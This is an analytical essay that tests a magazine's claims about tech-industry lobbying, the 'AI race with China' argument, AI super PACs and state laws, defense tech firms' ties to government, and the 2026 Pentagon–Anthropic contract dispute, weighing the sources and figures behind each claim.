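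The Daily Herald reported, citing people familiar with Helberg's group, that he and his associates were preparing an executive order to dismantle the Biden administration's AI rules if Trump won a second term. Helberg declined to comment. Trump, who had publicly promised to repeal Biden's AI order, did so on his first day back in office. This is the closest the evidence comes to tracing an effect on policy, but the report came out before the election, so it cannot show whether Trump's staff used the draft.

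### The American Edge Project's $85 million

The magazine article's most specific charge is that Meta, Facebook's parent company, spent over $85 million on a "dark money influence campaign lobbying against AI regulation" through American Edge. Dark money is political spending by groups that don't have to disclose their donors. Grantable's *American Edge* lists the group's tax filings by year. The group's financial year ends in October, according to Cause IQ's *American Edge*.

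| Year ending in October | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.0 million | $2.7 million |
| 2021 | $34.0 million | $21.6 million |
| 2022 | $47.5 million | $46.8 million |
| 2023 | $31.9 million | $30.4 million |
| 2024 | $24.1 million | $34.0 million |
| 2025 | $26.1 million | $28.2 million |

The group's revenue for the first three years adds up to $85.5 million, which is evidently the author's figure. Reporters have tied less than half of it to Meta. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* attributes $38 million to the company and lists the source of the other $47.5 million as unknown. The $38 million attribution depends partly on an unnamed person who works with the group and told CNBC that a $34 million gift came from Facebook. Newsio copied the CNBC report. Meta is the obvious candidate for the rest, but the filings do not name it.

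A bigger problem is that American Edge had already spent $71 million by the end of the third year, on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That left at most about $14 million of the $85 million for the fight over AI that followed.

In those early years the group mostly fought antitrust bills, which would have limited the power of the largest tech companies. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* describes 24 member organizations warning legislators that new laws could make the American tech industry lose its "competitive edge". The magazine should have known this, because Clifton had already written an article for it about American Edge, which he described as a campaign that used fear of China and Russia to oppose antitrust, privacy and other tech rules.

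American Edge turned to AI in 2024. Transformer found that it spent between $150,000 and $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads about AI from February to June. One of them called AI regulation "pro-China legislation", the phrase that Responsible Statecraft quotes. The ads cost about 0.2% of the $85 million. The group also placed op-eds and sponsored Washington newsletters, but outsiders cannot work out what share of the money went to AI in total. Its 2023 filing, which Intellispect reproduces, describes a single general program and lists $28.8 million of the year's $30.4 million in spending under "other" fees for services. For a figure covering the AI years, the $82 million that American Edge took in from 2023 to 2025 would have been a better starting point, though the donors and the split between topics are also unknown.

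Doug Kelly, the group's chief executive, told Transformer that China has a $1.4 trillion plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader and that the campaign informs people about this threat. He also denied that the group hides its backer, saying in The Washington Post's *Facebook-funded American Edge waged a war against regulation* that it had displayed Facebook's name prominently since its launch. Kelly did not explain in either answer which AI bills would help China, and the ads did not identify the "misguided legislation" they opposed.

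The antitrust history supports the magazine's case better than the $85 million figure does, because it shows the companies giving the same warning about quite different rules, so they probably did not arrive at it by studying any one of them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large tech companies, collected examples in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 hearing included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies", and he argued that consent rules for facial recognition risked letting Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper on the national security dangers of House antitrust bills. Twelve former defense and intelligence officials followed with a similar letter, and *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organizations that big tech companies funded or were linked to.

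The institute's analysis includes a timeline of these contacts and describes it much as the magazine's article does, so the timeline may not be the magazine's original work. The analysis also includes a case where the argument failed. President Biden's July 2021 executive order on competition said that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home, not tolerance of domestic monopolies. Some conservatives who worry about China also rejected the companies' claim. The Heritage Foundation's *Big Tech Promotes a Big Lie* calls it "bogus fearmongering".

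### Super PACs and state laws

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). The group announced that it had raised $100 million. It supports candidates who favor the industry's agenda and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started its own super PAC the next month, according to *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation as state policies mount*.

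Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported on Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future. The group runs ads on issues instead of candidates, and as a nonprofit it can keep its donors secret. In May 2026, WIRED reported that the group was paying influencers to warn about China. Responsible Statecraft's complaint about American Edge fits Build American AI better, because Build American AI exists to campaign on AI policy.

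Supporters of limits on AI also have a super PAC, Guardrails Alliance. Its board includes Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) argued that the United States and China should make AI safety a shared priority.

The industry's main goal has been to replace state rules with federal ones. Companies say that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow them down in the race with China. In 2025 a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years nearly entered the federal budget, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The magazine's author had thought national security arguments "especially potent at the national level", but they did not persuade the Senate to keep the proposal.

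California is a more mixed case. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", and the governor vetoed the bill. The magazine acknowledges that opponents also argued it would hurt innovation, so it isn't clear that the China argument led to the veto. A year later the state passed an AI safety law. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research group, described "a crazy turnaround" in which the governor convened a panel, the panel published a report, and the legislature adopted its recommendations in a less controversial bill.

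The California law is evidence against the prediction that regulation only gets harder with time, although legislators succeeded partly because they asked for less. Opponents of the industry have also started to use the China argument. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues that people will not use AI they do not trust, so overriding state safeguards would slow adoption and make it harder to beat China.

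### "When the Chips are Down"

The fullest study of how the industry uses the AI race with China is "When the Chips are Down", a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Hashim. It is a history of what companies said about China and what policies they were asking for at the time. Liu set out much of it in a 2026 Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on newspaper ads, hearings, company submissions to government and interviews with China specialists. This method is good at showing who made the argument and when, but it cannot show what officials would have done if nobody had made it.

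Hashim is an author of the paper, was interviewed by the magazine, and edits Transformer, which published both Liu's article and the report on the American Edge ads. The magazine, Transformer and the paper are therefore not three independent sources. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. Liu's article still lists the foundation among the groups that appear to have shaped Biden's AI policy.

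Liu cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organization needed billions in government funding to keep up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things a person can.) One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Liu also points to OpenAI's comments on Trump's 2025 AI plan, which mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

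The companies do not all want the same policy. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, says that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily, and therefore wants tighter limits on selling China advanced chips. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each position benefits the company that holds it, or at least does not hurt it. Since both sides invoke China, the argument alone cannot explain which side wins.

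Officials also use the argument to defend decisions they have already made. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's AI order. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said the model showed that Trump "was right to rescind" the order, which he said had hamstrung American companies. Trump had promised the repeal months before R1 was released.

Liu also argues that the race is partly imaginary. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they want AGI, has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. This is a good argument against the claim that Beijing is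 racing to build AGI, but a much weaker one against the claim that Chinese companies are close behind American ones, which they could be without a state plan.

### How close China is

Toner argued in *Foreign Affairs* that fears that regulation would let China take the lead in AI were overblown. According to CSET's summary of the essay, Chinese systems lagged behind American ones and relied heavily on American research. The magazine quotes Toner dismissing a "groundless sense of anxiety" about Chinese AI.

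That description is out of date. In 2026 Brookings put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind, and ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* cites a Stanford index that gives American companies a narrow lead. Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* makes the strongest claim. It says two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, nearly match the leading American ones at lower cost, and concludes that China "has nearly caught up" and that Americans should drop their "fashionable AI fears".

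The Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November 2026 that American firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash had adopted Chinese open models, which anyone can download and adapt, because they were cheap and worked well. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the chairs called this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and build up American alternatives. This complicates the magazine's criticism of Meta as reckless for publishing its own advanced models, because a country that discourages its companies from releasing open models may find its start-ups using Chinese ones. But the chairs' remedy includes new restrictions on AI, so they were not arguing against regulation in general.

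A small lead does strengthen the China argument, because a rule that delayed American companies by six months would matter more. It is unclear whether safety rules would delay them that long. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that a model's quality depends mostly on the computing power used to train it, where the United States is well ahead. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in one year.

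China also narrowed the gap while regulating AI at home. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, describes Chinese rules, assessments and technical standards that have grown in stages since 2022. Beijing may not enforce them strictly, but their existence weakens the claim that regulating AI makes a country fall behind. Opponents of new rules have a better argument that does not involve China. Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony*, told a congressional hearing that existing laws on civil rights, product defects and deceptive business practices can deal with many harms from AI.

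### AI leaders ask for a slower pace

In September 2026 Amodei called on governments to help slow the development of the most powerful models. According to Carr, Amodei's plan starts with independent evaluators inside AI companies, moves on to regulation and coordination among democracies, and ends with global agreements that include China. Axios reported that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treats it as a set of new commitments from the companies' leaders.

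Two years after the magazine described AI companies as using China to keep regulators away, the heads of several leading companies were asking for regulation, and much of the resistance came from the government. TechRadar reported Vice President JD Vance's remark about the companies in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. In November Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training runs. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves and keep competitors out.

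Sacks, like the magazine, accuses a company of taking a position because of what it stands to gain. A large company may well prefer strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and an investor in start-ups may prefer no rules. But if the profit motive can explain both support for regulation and opposition to it, it cannot show which side is right.

The companies are also divided. Altman supported a slower pace a year after OpenAI's president helped launch a $100 million super PAC against AI regulation. Amodei still regards China as a danger and has long wanted to deny it advanced chips, but his position shows that fear of China need not lead to opposing regulation. Carr objects that Amodei's plan treats China as the difficult last participant in a system that others must build first, even though China already has many rules of its own.

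## 2025 and 2026: defense tech firms with allies in government

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, defense tech firms gained allies in the government that buys from them. Nick Cleveland-Stout's *Tech bros go to Washington*, published in Responsible Statecraft in May 2025, covers that year's Hill and Valley Forum. Jacob Helberg, the forum's co-founder, opened the day by calling Trump "objectively and truly a sample of one". Trump had picked Helberg, a Palantir adviser, as under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment. House Speaker Mike Johnson told the executives that they "always have a welcome mat" at the Capitol, and Jack Reed, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, also praised them.

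Helberg's nomination shows that the industry had access, but the job deals with economic policy, not weapons purchases. *The War Over Defense Tech*, an October 2025 essay in the *New York Review of Books*, gives a better example. It reports that a former Anduril director became under secretary of the Army, which is a customer of both Anduril and Palantir. His appointment puts him close to decisions that affect his old employer, though it doesn't prove that he favors it.

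### The new lobbyists

Cleveland-Stout's main finding was that venture capital firms had begun hiring lobbyists, as weapons makers have long done. After the November 2024 election, Andreessen Horowitz hired BGR Government Affairs, Cornerstone Government Affairs and Miller Strategies, which has ties to Trump, to work on AI and other issues. General Catalyst and Sequoia Capital had registered their first lobbyists in 2024, while Joe Biden was still president. The founder of one defense tech firm told Cleveland-Stout, "It's all marketing," and called lobbying a "game" that the start-ups had learned from Lockheed Martin and Boeing.

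American lobbying disclosures list the client, the amount and the subject, but not what an official did after a meeting. Congress.wiki's *Palantir Technologies Inc* lists four reports by the company's own lobbyists, with spending of about $6.0 million in total. They cover parts of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act on Army intelligence, space command and control, and Air Force data analytics, all areas in which Palantir could sell software. If the four reports cover one year, spending has risen only modestly from about $5 million in 2023. Palantir also spent over $2 million on thirteen outside lobbying firms in the first half of 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group.

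Cleveland-Stout based the rest of his case against Palantir on the Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025). The group found that Palantir had hired veterans of the White House, the Defense Department, the CIA and Congress. It also found that people moved regularly between the company and the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military.

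The Cicero Institute, a think tank started by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, is best known for its work on homelessness. Sludge's *Lonsdale Nonprofit Lobbies on Defense Policy Tied to His Investments* (2026) reported that the institute lobbies the federal government only under another name and only on Pentagon purchasing. Lonsdale has invested in Palantir, Anduril, Saronic and Epirus, which could all benefit from this lobbying.

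Cleveland-Stout does not mention China in his report. The one bill he links to Palantir's lobbyists is a $14 billion aid package for Israel, which had agreed to a partnership with the company the year before. His report is good evidence that these firms pay for influence, but not that they use China to get it.

In January 2025, Responsible Statecraft's opinion piece *New monopoly?* had made a stronger accusation. It covered a *Financial Times* report that Palantir and Anduril were forming a consortium to bid jointly for military contracts, with SpaceX, OpenAI, Saronic and Scale AI among the likely members, and said that this "signals an intention to collude, rather than compete". But the piece's own source, Alex Fishman, an investor who used to work at Palantir, said that Palantir would coordinate while SpaceX handled space, Anduril drones and OpenAI the AI models. Companies that sell such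 different things give up little competition by bidding together.

The piece is more convincing about Anduril's software. Anduril was inviting other suppliers to connect their products to Lattice, its operating system for autonomous machines. If enough do, the Pentagon could find Anduril hard to replace even when a rival makes a better drone. The piece also quotes Jay Malave, then Lockheed's chief financial officer, who expected that a drive for efficiency might lead to a higher budget request. The request did rise, to $1.5 trillion for 2027.

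### A defense expo in Minnesota

Shana Marshall says SCSP did not approve her registration for the 2025 AI Expo. She guessed that her article in the magazine the year before "might have something to do with it", probably meaning the June 2024 list of "unhinged" comments from the previous expo. She reports no explanation from SCSP, and the reason may have been more routine.

She went instead to Creative Disruptors By The Lakes, an event in Minnesota, and wrote about it in Responsible Statecraft's *In Silicon Valley, Hegseth is just one link*. She dates it only to "last fall", but she mentions tributes to the victims of September 11 and to Charlie Kirk, the conservative activist who was fatally shot on September 10, 2025. Metro State University (2025) described a two-day retreat of the Creative Defense Foundation on September 11, 2025, which is almost certainly the same event.

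Traditionally the military decides what weapon it needs and pays a company to develop it. The speakers in Minnesota wanted the military to describe a problem and leave the design to companies, which would develop weapons on their own and then sell them. Marshall objects that this works for Apple because millions of people buy laptops, while there is only one Pentagon. The companies therefore need foreign buyers, and the speakers had several ideas for reaching them:

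- ask foreign customers what they need before the design work starts;
- make and assemble American weapons at sites around the world;
- widen an exemption that lets the United States, Britain and Australia exchange weapons and military technology without the usual approvals;
- make sales between governments work more like direct commercial sales, which are often faster and cheaper for the buyer.

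The Pentagon bought Anduril's self-funded Fury jet, which is a partial answer to Marshall. But Anduril is also seeking business abroad. Shone (2026) reported in *Anduril* that the company was one of four shortlisted for a British "wingman" drone, and that Donald Trump Jr. is among its investors.

Marshall thinks the plan assumes rising tension around the world. She calls this assumption "implicit", so it is her reading rather than a speaker's claim. It also departs from the China argument, because a company that hopes to sell to dozens of governments profits from whatever each of them fears, and for many that is not China.

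Marshall gives more concrete examples of former officials in the business. Yisroel Brumer, once acting head of the Pentagon office that assesses what weapons programs cost, now runs DEFCON AI, which sells simulation software to speed up government purchasing. Its main investor is Red Cell Partners, where former defense secretary Mark Esper is a managing partner. She does not report that either man won a contract through his old contacts.

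Metro State's guest list would have helped Marshall's case. It includes the chairman of the House panel that writes the Pentagon's budget; Betty McCollum, the panel's senior Democrat, who received an award from the foundation; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Marshall mentions none of them, though she describes a BlackRock employee with barbecue sauce on his shirt. Lockheed and Boeing, which the "disrupters" hoped to disrupt, also attended.

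### The 2026 forum and the war with Iran

The United States was at war with Iran when the next Hill and Valley Forum met in March 2026. Cleveland-Stout went again, and reported in Responsible Statecraft's *Iran is real, but defense techies still prefer war gaming China* that none of the day's 25 sessions was about the war. Several of the companies present were deeply involved in it. The military was using Palantir's Maven, which classifies targets and recommends weapons for striking them. Maven used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. In letters, 166 lawmakers had asked whether AI played a part in a strike on a girls' school in Minab that killed 180 children, and the Pentagon was still investigating.

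Cleveland-Stout inferred that Silicon Valley's founders are "far more comfortable" preparing for a war with China than connecting their work to a real war with a rising death toll. Weapons are easier to sell for a hypothetical war, since no weapon has yet failed in it and nobody has died. Some companies were founded to prepare for that war. Noema's *Silicon Valley Goes To War* describes one of them, Ares Industries, which set out to build cheap anti-ship missiles for a possible fight with China in the Taiwan Strait.

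Still, there is a less embarrassing explanation for the lack of sessions on Iran. The forum began as "a small anti-China supper club", according to *Welcome to the war party*, a *Washington Post* report on the same event (Dwoskin, 2026). It would naturally focus on China, and the organizers may have settled the program before the fighting began. Palantir's Shyam Sankar did discuss the war on stage, calling it "the ultimate exercise" and saying that the Pentagon should be trying out 154 versions of a cheap attack drone to find the ten that work.

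In the lobby, several people told Cleveland-Stout that the war with Iran could be fought more cheaply, then gave him their business cards. Others pointed to Iran's Shahed drones as proof that America needs cheap drones too. Shaun Maguire of Sequoia wanted the military to learn from how quickly it had crippled Iran's air defenses and apply the lesson "to other theaters".

The most serious reply came from the founder of a weapons company. The United States and Israel had used over 11,000 munitions in Iran, and he said that sending the stockpile to the Middle East "undercuts deterrence in the Pacific". He has a commercial interest in the issue, but people outside the industry share the worry. Fox News' *US could run out of key missiles 'in about a week'* quotes an analyst who warned that this could happen in a war with China, and Senate appropriators have also written about low stocks. The founder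 also said that air power alone had never changed a regime. On Iran, at least, he was close to agreement with Responsible Statecraft, which favors restraint. Cleveland-Stout could have made more of this, since it shows that worry about China can be a reason to oppose another war.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The forum also took place in the middle of a fight between the Pentagon and one of its AI suppliers. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the dates from the court's opinion:

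| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into AI contracts |
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei until February 27 to accept such a term |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally finds that Claude poses a supply chain risk |
| March 6 | The Pentagon orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |

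At the forum, Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens gave a speech that seemed aimed at Anthropic. He said a company may decline to work with the government, but that there is "no moral neutrality in that decision". He blamed the engineers who protested Project Maven in the 2010s for helping make China "stronger, richer and more emboldened than ever". The China argument is usually directed at officials, but Stephens directed it at other technology companies.

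Other people there thought the Pentagon had gone too far. An executive whose company serves AI data centers called the blacklisting "ridiculous". An executive at a venture capital firm said so few companies objected publicly because they wanted to protect their good relations with the administration, and "if it were another administration, they might be speaking a little louder". Golden Dome, the missile defense system Trump has ordered, may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to contractors.

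Cleveland-Stout wrote that Hegseth had cut Anthropic off from all military contractors. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, Hegseth did say that no contractor could do any business with the company, but the measure that survived in court is narrower. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar Anthropic's products from Defense Department work. The majority held that officials had reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the Pentagon considered authorized. In a separate case that summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. Anthropic is considering a further appeal in the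 Washington case.

Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that by late October it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. They said the military was relying more on OpenAI and struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, though the reports they link to on that struggle date from March. Other AI companies had signed deals that appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses their models.

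In this dispute, the government demanded fewer limits, and the supplier lost its military business by refusing. That doesn't fit well with the idea that AI companies push weapons on a passive government. Toh and Mullins draw a different lesson, closer to the magazine's. They argue that decades of privatization have left the Pentagon dependent on a few companies, so even a quarrel it wins in court damages it.

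### What the firms have won

Cleveland-Stout listed three "wins" for the alliance of politicians and technology companies in Trump's first year: industry-friendly procurement reform, more investment in drones, and faster use of AI by the military.

According to Cleveland-Stout's summary, orders Trump signed in 2025 told the Pentagon to prefer commercial products to custom ones, cut its purchasing rules and put speed ahead of testing. In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas, Hegseth announced further changes. Naughton (2026), in *Guess who the US military just recruited?*, called the speech a "surprisingly compelling" attack on the Pentagon's cozy relations with its old contractors. These changes affect how the Pentagon is supposed to buy, but the newer firms benefit only if it then buys from them.

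The Pentagon wants a large increase in drone spending, but the increase is for 2027 and still depends on Congress, so this was a smaller win than it sounded in March 2026.

Military AI has moved fastest. The Blaze's *How the Military Is Computing the Killing Chain* describes Pentagon memos that would give every analyst, logistician and staff officer an AI assistant through the GenAI.mil program. Another project would develop AI agents to manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The memos also call for results that people can interpret, which offers some protection, though it is vague.

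Palantir and Anduril are growing quickly from a modest base. *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Palantir took in nearly $2 billion from the US government in 2025, much of it from the Defense Department. In July 2025 the company signed a $10 billion agreement with the Army. The website of the German Missions in Canada calls this a "strategic handover" of military functions, but notes that the deal combined 75 existing agreements, so part of the sum covers software the Army was already buying. The $10 billion is also the agreement's maximum value. Anduril projects $4.3 billion in revenue for 2026 from all its customers, including the Pentagon.

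*The Business of Military AI*, a March 2026 report from the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, found that both companies had increased their share of defense revenue faster than most comparable contractors. In May 2025 investors valued Palantir as highly as Lockheed and RTX combined, though that valuation reflected the company's expected earnings rather than what the Pentagon had agreed to pay it.

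### Lobbying, war or Pentagon demand

The case that lobbying influenced policy is strongest for procurement reform. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has described a 7,000-word document in which Anduril asked the Pentagon to bring its technology purchasing into line with "industry best practices", and Trump's orders moved in the same direction. The Brennan Center also found that industry leaders were playing a larger role in setting policy on how the Pentagon buys, tests and oversees the technology they sell. The China argument also appears here. On its "American Dynamism" page, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) discusses a possible conflict with China and urges the government to remove procurement barriers that keep newer companies out.

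But people who didn't sell drones had wanted similar reforms for years, some of them also with China in mind. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025) argues that slow, careful purchasing may be prudent in peacetime but could be fatal in a war with China, when the military would have to adapt quickly. Lobbyists probably influenced the details and speed of the reform more than the basic idea.

Recent wars explain more of the demand for drones than lobbying does. Ukraine had shown what cheap drones could do before most of the venture firms had registered a lobbyist, and the Pentagon announced Replicator in 2023. Iran then showed it again by using Shahed drones against American forces. Even the sellers relied on this experience, and the exhibits in Minnesota included captured Russian Shaheds and a Ukrainian flight simulator. Lobbying may still decide which company gets the order, but that matters more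 to Anduril's business than to the size of the drone budget.

In military AI, the Pentagon has pushed hardest, as its treatment of Anthropic shows. Reason's *The Pentagon is eating Silicon Valley* (2026) reverses Responsible Statecraft's account, arguing that a surge in military spending has drawn technology companies away from consumers and toward government contracts. The two accounts are compatible, because a company drawn to government contracts will soon hire lobbyists to keep the money coming, and some of its staff will end up in government.

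The companies also change their arguments to suit whoever is in power. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Palantir hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator from Montana, for a role he described as advisory and "not lobbying". Later that month, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported that the company was emphasizing the protection of civilians with a divided Washington in mind.
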